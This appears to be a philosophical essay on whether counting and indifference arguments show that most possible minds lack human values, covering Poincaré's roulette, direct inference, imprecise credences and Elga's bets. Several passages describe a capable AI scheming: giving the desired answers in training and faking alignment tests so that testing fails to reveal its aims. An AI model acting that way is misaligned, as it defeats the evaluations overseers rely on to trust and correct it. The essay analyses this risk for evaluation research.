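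Defenders have several answers to these examples. Steven Byrnes argues that success in training doesn't narrow down the goals of a very capable AI, because an AI with almost any goal could pursue that goal by giving the right answers in training and waiting. Proteins can't pretend to work, so natural selection doesn't face this problem with them. But Byrnes accepts that counting arguments would provide negligible evidence of doom if we could rule out this kind of scheming for other reasons, and he doubts that simple game-playing AIs are capable of such scheming.

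Another commenter cited one of those simpler AIs, from a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues. It was trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds fixed the problem, even though astronomically many other strange rules would also have matched those rounds. The defender of "all reasonable measures" replied that most of the simple rules that fit the training data still don't generalize the way people want. The commenter asked why that wouldn't also rule out image recognition, or chatbots that follow instructions in other languages after training on instructions in English. These successes are good evidence against a general version of the defender's argument, but they don't test AIs capable of Byrnes's kind of scheming.

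A different answer is that selection favours a function, not the human way of performing it. Legs are useful for moving around, but dolphins, which are cleverer than mice, move without them. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a mind has to find things out but can do so without enjoying discovery as humans do. Similarly, training might produce an AI that gets along with people for reasons unrelated to caring about them.

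This answer is good when the process rewards only results, but weaker when it also rewards resemblance to humans. Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that developers begin by training today's AIs on a vast amount of human content. Belrose asks whether minds trained on similar data might arrive at similar concepts and values, much as unrelated species evolve similar bodies. If so, minds with human-like concepts and values could make up a large share of what training produces but a tiny share of all other possible minds.

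The two sides of the May 2026 exchange ended up closer than they began. The defender compared the count to a growing mole with blurred edges, which is worrying even though a doctor's examination would tell us more. The sceptic agreed that counting arguments are some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how people actually train AIs. The defender's own illustrative figures fit this view, because nearly all of the final figure comes from assumptions about training. The figures start at 1 in 10^9999 for a random network, rise to about 20 percent after training on general data, and reach perhaps 50 percent after further training.

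### Why the weighting doesn't matter in roulette

In some cases, the choice of weighting makes almost no difference. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré explained one of them in the 1890s with what became known as the method of arbitrary functions. Imagine a roulette wheel with 36 pockets, alternately red and black, where the distance the wheel turns determines the colour. Let that distance, measured in turns, have a probability density that rises to a single peak of height h and then falls.

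Pair each red pocket with the black one next to it. Within a pair, the two colours have nearly the same probability, and the difference is at most the width of a pocket times the change in the density across the pair. All these changes together add up to at most 2h, from the rise and the fall. If each pocket has width w, the probability of red therefore differs from 1/2 by at most

w × h.

For a bell curve with a standard deviation of one turn, h is about 0.4. Since w is 1/36 of a turn, the probability of red is between 48.9 and 51.1 percent. It doesn't matter whether the croupier usually spins gently or hard. The result fails only if the croupier can control the wheel to within about a pocket.

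The important feature of the wheel is that every small range of spins contains red and black outcomes in the same proportion, which the philosopher Michael Strevens calls microconstancy. Microconstancy also protects the result from Bertrand's paradox, because a smooth relabelling stretches neighbouring pockets by almost the same amount. In the example of a mind with two aims, suppose that a mind has human values whenever the third decimal place of t is 7, instead of when t is at least 0.9. An even spread over t now gives 10.0 percent, and the two ratios give 9.7 and 12.0 percent. A finer pattern would bring all three closer to 10 percent.

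The defenders would be right about every smooth weighting if human values were scattered through mind space like this, with the same tiny proportion in every small region, but there is little reason to think they are. A mind that cares slightly more about people than another mind with human values will normally have human values too, so the minds we want probably form connected regions, like the stretch above 0.9. Goldstein's bad networks show that good and bad networks can be close neighbours, which looks a little more like a roulette wheel. But if the two alternated in fixed proportions and training landed on them like a ball, training would regularly produce bad ones. Minds with human values may also be much more common near AIs trained on human writing than elsewhere, in which case their share depends on how much weight we put there.

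### A procedure for checking the verdict

Without microconstancy, we have to try the weightings one at a time. The following steps make it harder to choose them for the sake of the answer:

1. Fix the population, the threshold for human values and the verdict before calculating anything. "Below one half" and "below one in a million" are different verdicts and need separate tests.
2. Write down the weightings. For goals with adjustable weights, include an even spread over the weights, over ratios in both directions and over the logarithm of the ratio. For programs, count each one once, then weight them by length in at least two independently designed languages, and by running time as well. For neural networks, include random settings of the weights that do well in training, and the results of training itself where there are any.
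3. Remove weightings that make known results of training look impossible, as an even spread over functions does with addition. Give a reason for every other removal that doesn't mention human values, and apply it equally to weightings that favour them and weightings that don't.
4. Vary every arbitrary limit, such as the maximum length of a program or the range of a weight.
5. Report the lowest and highest shares instead of an average.

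The majority verdict holds for every weighting on the list if the highest share of minds with human values is below one half. We should also compare the factor by which that share would have to grow to reach one half with the factor by which the shares already differ. If the first is smaller, a weighting that nobody thought of could easily reverse the verdict.

For example, suppose we raise the threshold for the mind with two aims, so that it has human values only if t is at least 0.985. The share of these minds with human values is then 0.06 percent under an even spread over (1 − t)/t, 0.6 percent over t, 6.0 percent over the logarithm of the ratio, and 33.7 percent over t/(1 − t). Most of them lack human values under all four weightings. But the shares differ by a factor of about 590, and the highest would have to grow by a factor of only 1.5 to reach one half. Raising the upper limit of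 t from 0.99 to 0.999 increases it to 93.4 percent, so the verdict fails at step 4.

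## From a share of mind space to a belief about a real system

Suppose a weighting passes every check, and minds with human values make up 1 percent of some class C under that weighting. We learn that a particular machine belongs to C and conclude that it has a 1 percent chance of having human values. Philosophers call this step direct inference. If we know that a share r of class C has property P and that a system is in C, we assign a credence of r to the system having P.

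The step is sound only if nothing else we know marks the system out from the rest of C. Bayes's theorem makes this condition exact. Let E be everything we know about the system apart from its membership of C. Among members of C, the odds that the system has P are

r/(1 − r) × P(E | it has P) / P(E | it lacks P).

The second fraction is the likelihood ratio. Our credence should equal r only if this ratio is 1, which means that E is just as likely for members with P as for members without it. If a jar holds 1,000 marbles, 10 of them red, and a blindfolded person takes one out, our credence that it is red should be 1 percent. If the red marbles are rough and the person was feeling for a rough one, our credence should be much higher, even though the share of red marbles in the jar is the same.

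Marbles also differ from possible minds in that they exist, so we can count each one once. Wilcox (2020), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference and Against the Wide Interval View*, mentions that the philosopher Paul Thorn accepts inferences from concrete proportions but rejects the principle of indifference, which concerns abstract proportions. On Thorn's view, we could reason from the share of existing AIs with human values, if we knew it, but not from a share of mind space.

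### Real AIs are not random draws

In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, a 2025 response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that the condition fails. Goertzel, a former head of research at the organization that became MIRI, has disagreed with Yudkowsky about this for years. He grants that a randomly chosen mind would probably have almost no chance of caring about humans, but says that choosing one at random would be bizarre and difficult. In his view, people will instead create "mind children" from a "very biased distribution" of minds that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He thinks the outcome depends on the design we choose, who controls the system, and which tasks shape its early learning.

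Goertzel is right that engineers don't draw minds at random. However, a distribution can be biased in any direction, and the two sides disagree about whether today's methods give an AI some version of human values. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that the book makes its claim about AIs built with anything like current techniques. Goertzel's objection therefore works against the argument from mind space but not against the book's argument about training.

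Someone who uses the share only as a starting credence, as in the earlier example of a million programs, does not need the condition but has to estimate the likelihood ratio.

### Updating from three starting points

For the mind with two aims, the share with human values was 1.1, 10.1 or 91.0 percent, depending on which of the three descriptions was given an even spread. Suppose a system of this kind passes a test that it is 20 times as likely to pass if it has human values. Starting from the lowest share, the odds that it has human values rise from 1:88 to 20:88, a probability of about 19 percent. Each further independent test of the same strength that it passes multiplies the odds by another 20.

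| Starting share | Starting odds | After one test | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 1 to 88 | 19% | 82% | 98.9% |
| 10.1% | 9 to 80 | 69% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| 91.0% | 81 to 8 | 99.5% | 99.98% | 99.999% |

After one test, whether we think the system probably has human values still depends on the starting point. Once the combined likelihood ratio passes 88, even the lowest credence is above one half, so all three starting points lead to the same answer. The three credences come within one percentage point of each other when the ratio reaches about 8,700. For the highest credence to drop below 1 percent, the evidence has to be about 1,000 times likelier if the system lacks human values than if it has them.

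Three tests help this much only if they are independent. If an AI without human values passes the first by working out what its developers want to see, it will probably pass the others in the same way. And if nine in ten such AIs would pass, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so the lowest credence barely changes. Steven Byrnes raised this difficulty about very capable systems.

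A share as small as 2^−100 needs a likelihood ratio of about 10^30 to reach even odds, but ordinary evidence can overcome very long odds. Suppose a lottery has ten million tickets and a newspaper prints the winning number. The paper gets the number right 99 percent of the time, and when it errs, every wrong number is equally likely. Before we saw the paper, each ticket had a one in ten million chance of having won, yet our credence in the printed number should now be 99 percent. The report has a likelihood ratio of almost a billion, because the paper would hardly ever print that particular number by mistake.

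Knowing how an AI is trained could be like the newspaper report, since developers aim at particular values rather than leaving them to chance. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about training, that knowledge could also be nearly worthless. Goertzel and Yudkowsky could agree on the share of mind space and still make opposite forecasts, because they disagree about the ratio.

### Three attitudes to an undetermined weighting

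Some people will find all three descriptions reasonable and have no grounds for choosing one. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* adapts an example that helps distinguish the attitudes they could take. Three urns each hold 100 marbles. The first holds 50 black marbles and 50 white ones. The second holds only black and white marbles, in unknown proportions. We know nothing about the colours in the third. For each urn, we have to say how likely it is that a marble drawn at random is black.

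For the urn with 50 of each, almost everyone says 1/2. For the other two, a supporter of indifference gives a single number. It is 1/2 for the urn of black and white marbles, but for the last urn it depends on the list of colours, as with Keynes's book cover. Some subjectivists instead allow any credence that is consistent with a person's other credences. The remaining option is an imprecise credence, which represents a person's opinion with a set of probability functions that may give different numbers.

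Mind space resembles the last urn. To apply the principle of indifference, we first have to justify a way of describing it. If any consistent credence is allowed, two people with the same evidence can assign 1 percent and 90 percent without either making a mistake. Someone who says "It will probably lack human values" is then expressing an opinion that nobody else has to share. With an imprecise credence, we could say that the probability is between 1.1 and 91.0 percent without being more exact.

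The philosopher James Joyce defended imprecise credences in 2005 and 2010. As Vallinder explains, Joyce thinks that even if we could always find the right list for applying indifference, a precise credence in a case like the last urn would amount to acting as if we had evidence that we don't have. Joyce holds that we should instead represent our beliefs with the set of all probability functions that our evidence doesn't exclude. We are then definitely more confident in one claim than in another only if every function in the set gives the first claim a higher probability.

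Two other examples show the appeal of this view. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010), a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and we have to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. In *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, Benétreau-Dupin (2014) considers the probability that an Elizabethan play has exactly 16,633 words. He would reply "What part of 'I don't have a clue' do you not understand?" to anyone who insisted on a number.

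According to Joyce, we should sometimes have a precise credence even when we don't know the chances. Suppose an urn contains coins with unknown biases, and for every coin with a chance α of landing heads there is another with a chance 1 − α. Someone picks a coin at random. It could have any bias, but because of the pairing, our credence in heads should be exactly 1/2. To get a precise credence for minds in this way, we would need to know of a similar pairing between minds with human values and minds without them.

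Carr (2019) defends a view on which a person has exact credences but is uncertain what the evidence supports. A simple version for minds gives each of the three descriptions a credence of one third. As with meta-indifference, the average starting share is 34.1 percent, and it rises to 91.2 percent after one test with a likelihood ratio of 20. That is far above 62 percent, the average of the three updated figures, because passing the test was more likely under the description that makes human values common. The credence in that description therefore rises from one third to about 82 percent.

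This calculation makes sense if the descriptions stand for rival hypotheses about how AIs acquire their aims. If they are only different ways to count the same possibilities, it is odd for one machine's test result to favour one of them. Someone with imprecise probabilities avoids this problem by updating each probability function separately, which leaves a range from 19 to 99.5 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives this as the standard updating rule.

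### More colours, less confidence

Wilcox uses two urns to argue against the widest imprecise credences. Each ball in the first urn is black or white, and each ball in the second is one of ten colours, including black and white. We know nothing about the proportions in either urn, and someone draws a ball from each. It seems we should be more confident that the ball from the first urn is black. The principle of indifference supports this, because it gives a probability of 1/2 that the first ball is black and 1/10 that the second is. But on what Wilcox calls the wide interval view, our credence should spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 in both cases, so we can't be more confident in one case than in the other.

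The intuition seems to help those who say that most minds lack human values. If adding colours should lower our confidence in black, adding possible goals should lower our confidence in any one goal. The May 2026 defender's question about anime cat-girls relies on a similar thought. However, Wilcox defends only a restricted principle of indifference. As Karge (2023), in *Second-Order Confidence in Supervaluationism*, sets out, it applies only if all these conditions hold:

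- our evidence doesn't favour any outcome over another;
- we have no evidence about the objective chances;
- there are finitely many outcomes;
- there is a uniquely correct way to divide them up.

A prize behind one of three doors meets the last condition, because the doors show how to divide the possibilities. Wilcox suggests that a list might be uniquely correct if experience has taught us that exactly one of its entries is true and nothing more detailed than that, but he expects this definition to have problems. We have no comparable way to divide up possible goals. We also have evidence about what developers are trying to produce, and Wilcox says in a note that he does not address infinite sets of outcomes. His argument may therefore work for urns without giving any probability for minds.

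Karge tries to reconcile the intuition with wide intervals by treating the set of probability functions as a committee. We count as more confident in one claim than another if more members vote for it, even if the vote isn't unanimous. With infinitely many members, he suggests measuring majorities by the length of the interval of probabilities they support, and leaves a rigorous treatment for later. This may capture how people think about urns, but it doesn't avoid the difficulty with minds, because measuring a majority by probability instead of by odds is again a choice of parametrization.

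### Bets that seem to reveal a credence

Someone who claims to have no precise credence still has to act, and their choices seem to reveal one. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a system has human values and nothing otherwise. A person with a credence of 30 percent, who cares only about expected money, will buy the ticket for less than $30 and sell it for more. We could find anyone's credence by offering a series of prices and noting where they switch from buying to selling. But a person whose credence runs from 1.1 to 91.0 percent would buy below $1.10 and sell above $91, and might refuse to do either in between.

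Elga argues that such refusals can be irrational. Let H be the claim that the system has human values. He offers two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

With a credence of p in H, the expected gain from A is 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive if p is below 60 percent. The expected gain from B is 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive if p is above 40 percent. Every precise credence therefore makes at least one of the bets attractive. The range from 1.1 to 91.0 percent includes values below 40 percent and above 60 percent, so a person with that range could refuse both bets. But accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, and Elga's bettor knows in advance that both will be offered.

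Elga considers several ways to avoid this result. We could bet according to the middle of the range, but then the ticket would have a single exact value, about $46, and there would be little point in objecting to precise credences. We could say that refusing A narrows the range to credences of at least 60 percent. But refusing a bet is no evidence about the machine, just as putting on a raincoat is no evidence of rain. Or we could say that anyone who refuses A must plan to accept B. Elga replies that a person who has refused A has the same beliefs about H, and the same possible gains and losses from B, as a person who never heard of A, so rationality can't require them to choose differently. He gives the same reply to the proposal that each refusal is rational but refusing both is not.

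The philosopher Isaac Levi accepts that a rational person may refuse both bets. This is hard to believe of someone who wants only money and can see that $5 is on offer. But even if Elga is right, he shows only that a perfectly rational person has some precise credence, and he says that the same evidence might permit several. The betting challenge therefore can't show that our credence should equal the small share rather than a larger number. It supports a person who bets at 90 percent as much as one who bets at 1 percent.

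Imprecise credences can also guide some decisions. One cautious rule, due to Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, is to pick the option with the highest minimum expected value across the probability functions we consider reliable. Suppose that switching on a machine is worth 1 if it has human values and −10 if it doesn't, while leaving it off is worth 0. Switching it on has a positive expected value only if our credence that it has human values is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. After one test the lowest credence is 19 percent, so the rule favors leaving the machine off. After three independent tests the lowest is 98.9 percent, so the rule favors switching it on. Elga notes that this rule often permits refusing both of his bets, which is a drawback its users have to accept.

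### Ranges that never narrow

The range from 1.1 to 91.0 percent moved close to certainty after three good tests because its endpoints were above 0 and below 1, and every function in it gave the tests the same likelihood ratio. If the range includes every credence strictly between 0 and 1, one test with a ratio of 20 doesn't change it. The test raises a function that started at 4.8 percent to 50 percent, and every other credence between 0 and 1 is still held by some function afterward. The same is true for any finite ratio.

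Vallinder calls this belief inertia and shows that limits alone don't always cure it. In an example from Joyce, we flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and see 500 heads. Consider a family of probability functions with two positive settings, α and β. Each gives heads on the first flip a probability of α/(α + β), and after y heads in n flips it gives the next flip a probability of

(α + y)/(α + β + n).

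With α = 13,000 and β = 1,000, the probability of heads starts at 92.9 percent and is still 90 percent after the 1,000 flips. With larger settings, the flips change the probability even less. So if we exclude only functions that start outside a range such as 5 to 95 percent, then however many flips we choose, some remaining functions will still be close to each end of that range afterwards. Vallinder proves that this remains true even if we also require every function to assign some probability to every range of possible biases.

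Joyce accepts that an extremely ignorant person can't learn from the flips. In his view, learning requires prior opinions about how data should change our beliefs, and such a person has none. A precise credence from this family does better in the long run, because enough flips will outweigh any fixed α and β.

For minds, the corresponding disagreement is about what tests show. Suppose that under some functions in our set, an AI with human values is 20 times likelier to pass a test than one without them, while under others the two are equally likely to pass, because an AI with different aims would pass too. If an AI passes one test, the range widens from 1.1–91.0 percent to 1.1–99.5 percent. After it passes a hundred, the lower end is still 1.1 percent. More tests of the same kind can't raise the lower end, but research into whether AIs can fake passing them might.

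We could also restrict the set. If α + β can't exceed 10, for instance, every function gives heads a probability between 49.5 and 50.5 percent after 500 heads in 1,000 flips. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. But Vallinder thinks that restrictions pose a dilemma for Joyce. The more restrictions we impose, the easier it is to learn, but the further we go beyond our evidence, which was the complaint against indifference. He concludes that the choice of a starting set must be largely subjective, which leaves imprecise credences with less of an advantage over precise ones.

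### What the claim still rules out

Even someone with the widest possible range has reason not to assume that every sufficiently intelligent mind would share our values. Goertzel himself grants that, in theory, an arbitrarily intelligent mind could have an arbitrarily stupid value system. If so, it follows from the existence reading, without any measure, that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values.

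An optimist who claims only that nearly all intelligent minds share our values also needs a measure over mind space. Goertzel offers evidence instead. He argues that mammals are generally both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, that humans have broader compassion than most other mammals, and that training can already influence how language models behave.

This is the right kind of argument because it concerns how minds come to have their values, but the evidence from animals is weak. Mammals are related to one another and feed their young, so their warmth may come from that shared history rather than from their intelligence. An AI has no such history unless training supplies a substitute. A developer would need much better evidence than this to skip testing a system's aims because the system is intelligent.
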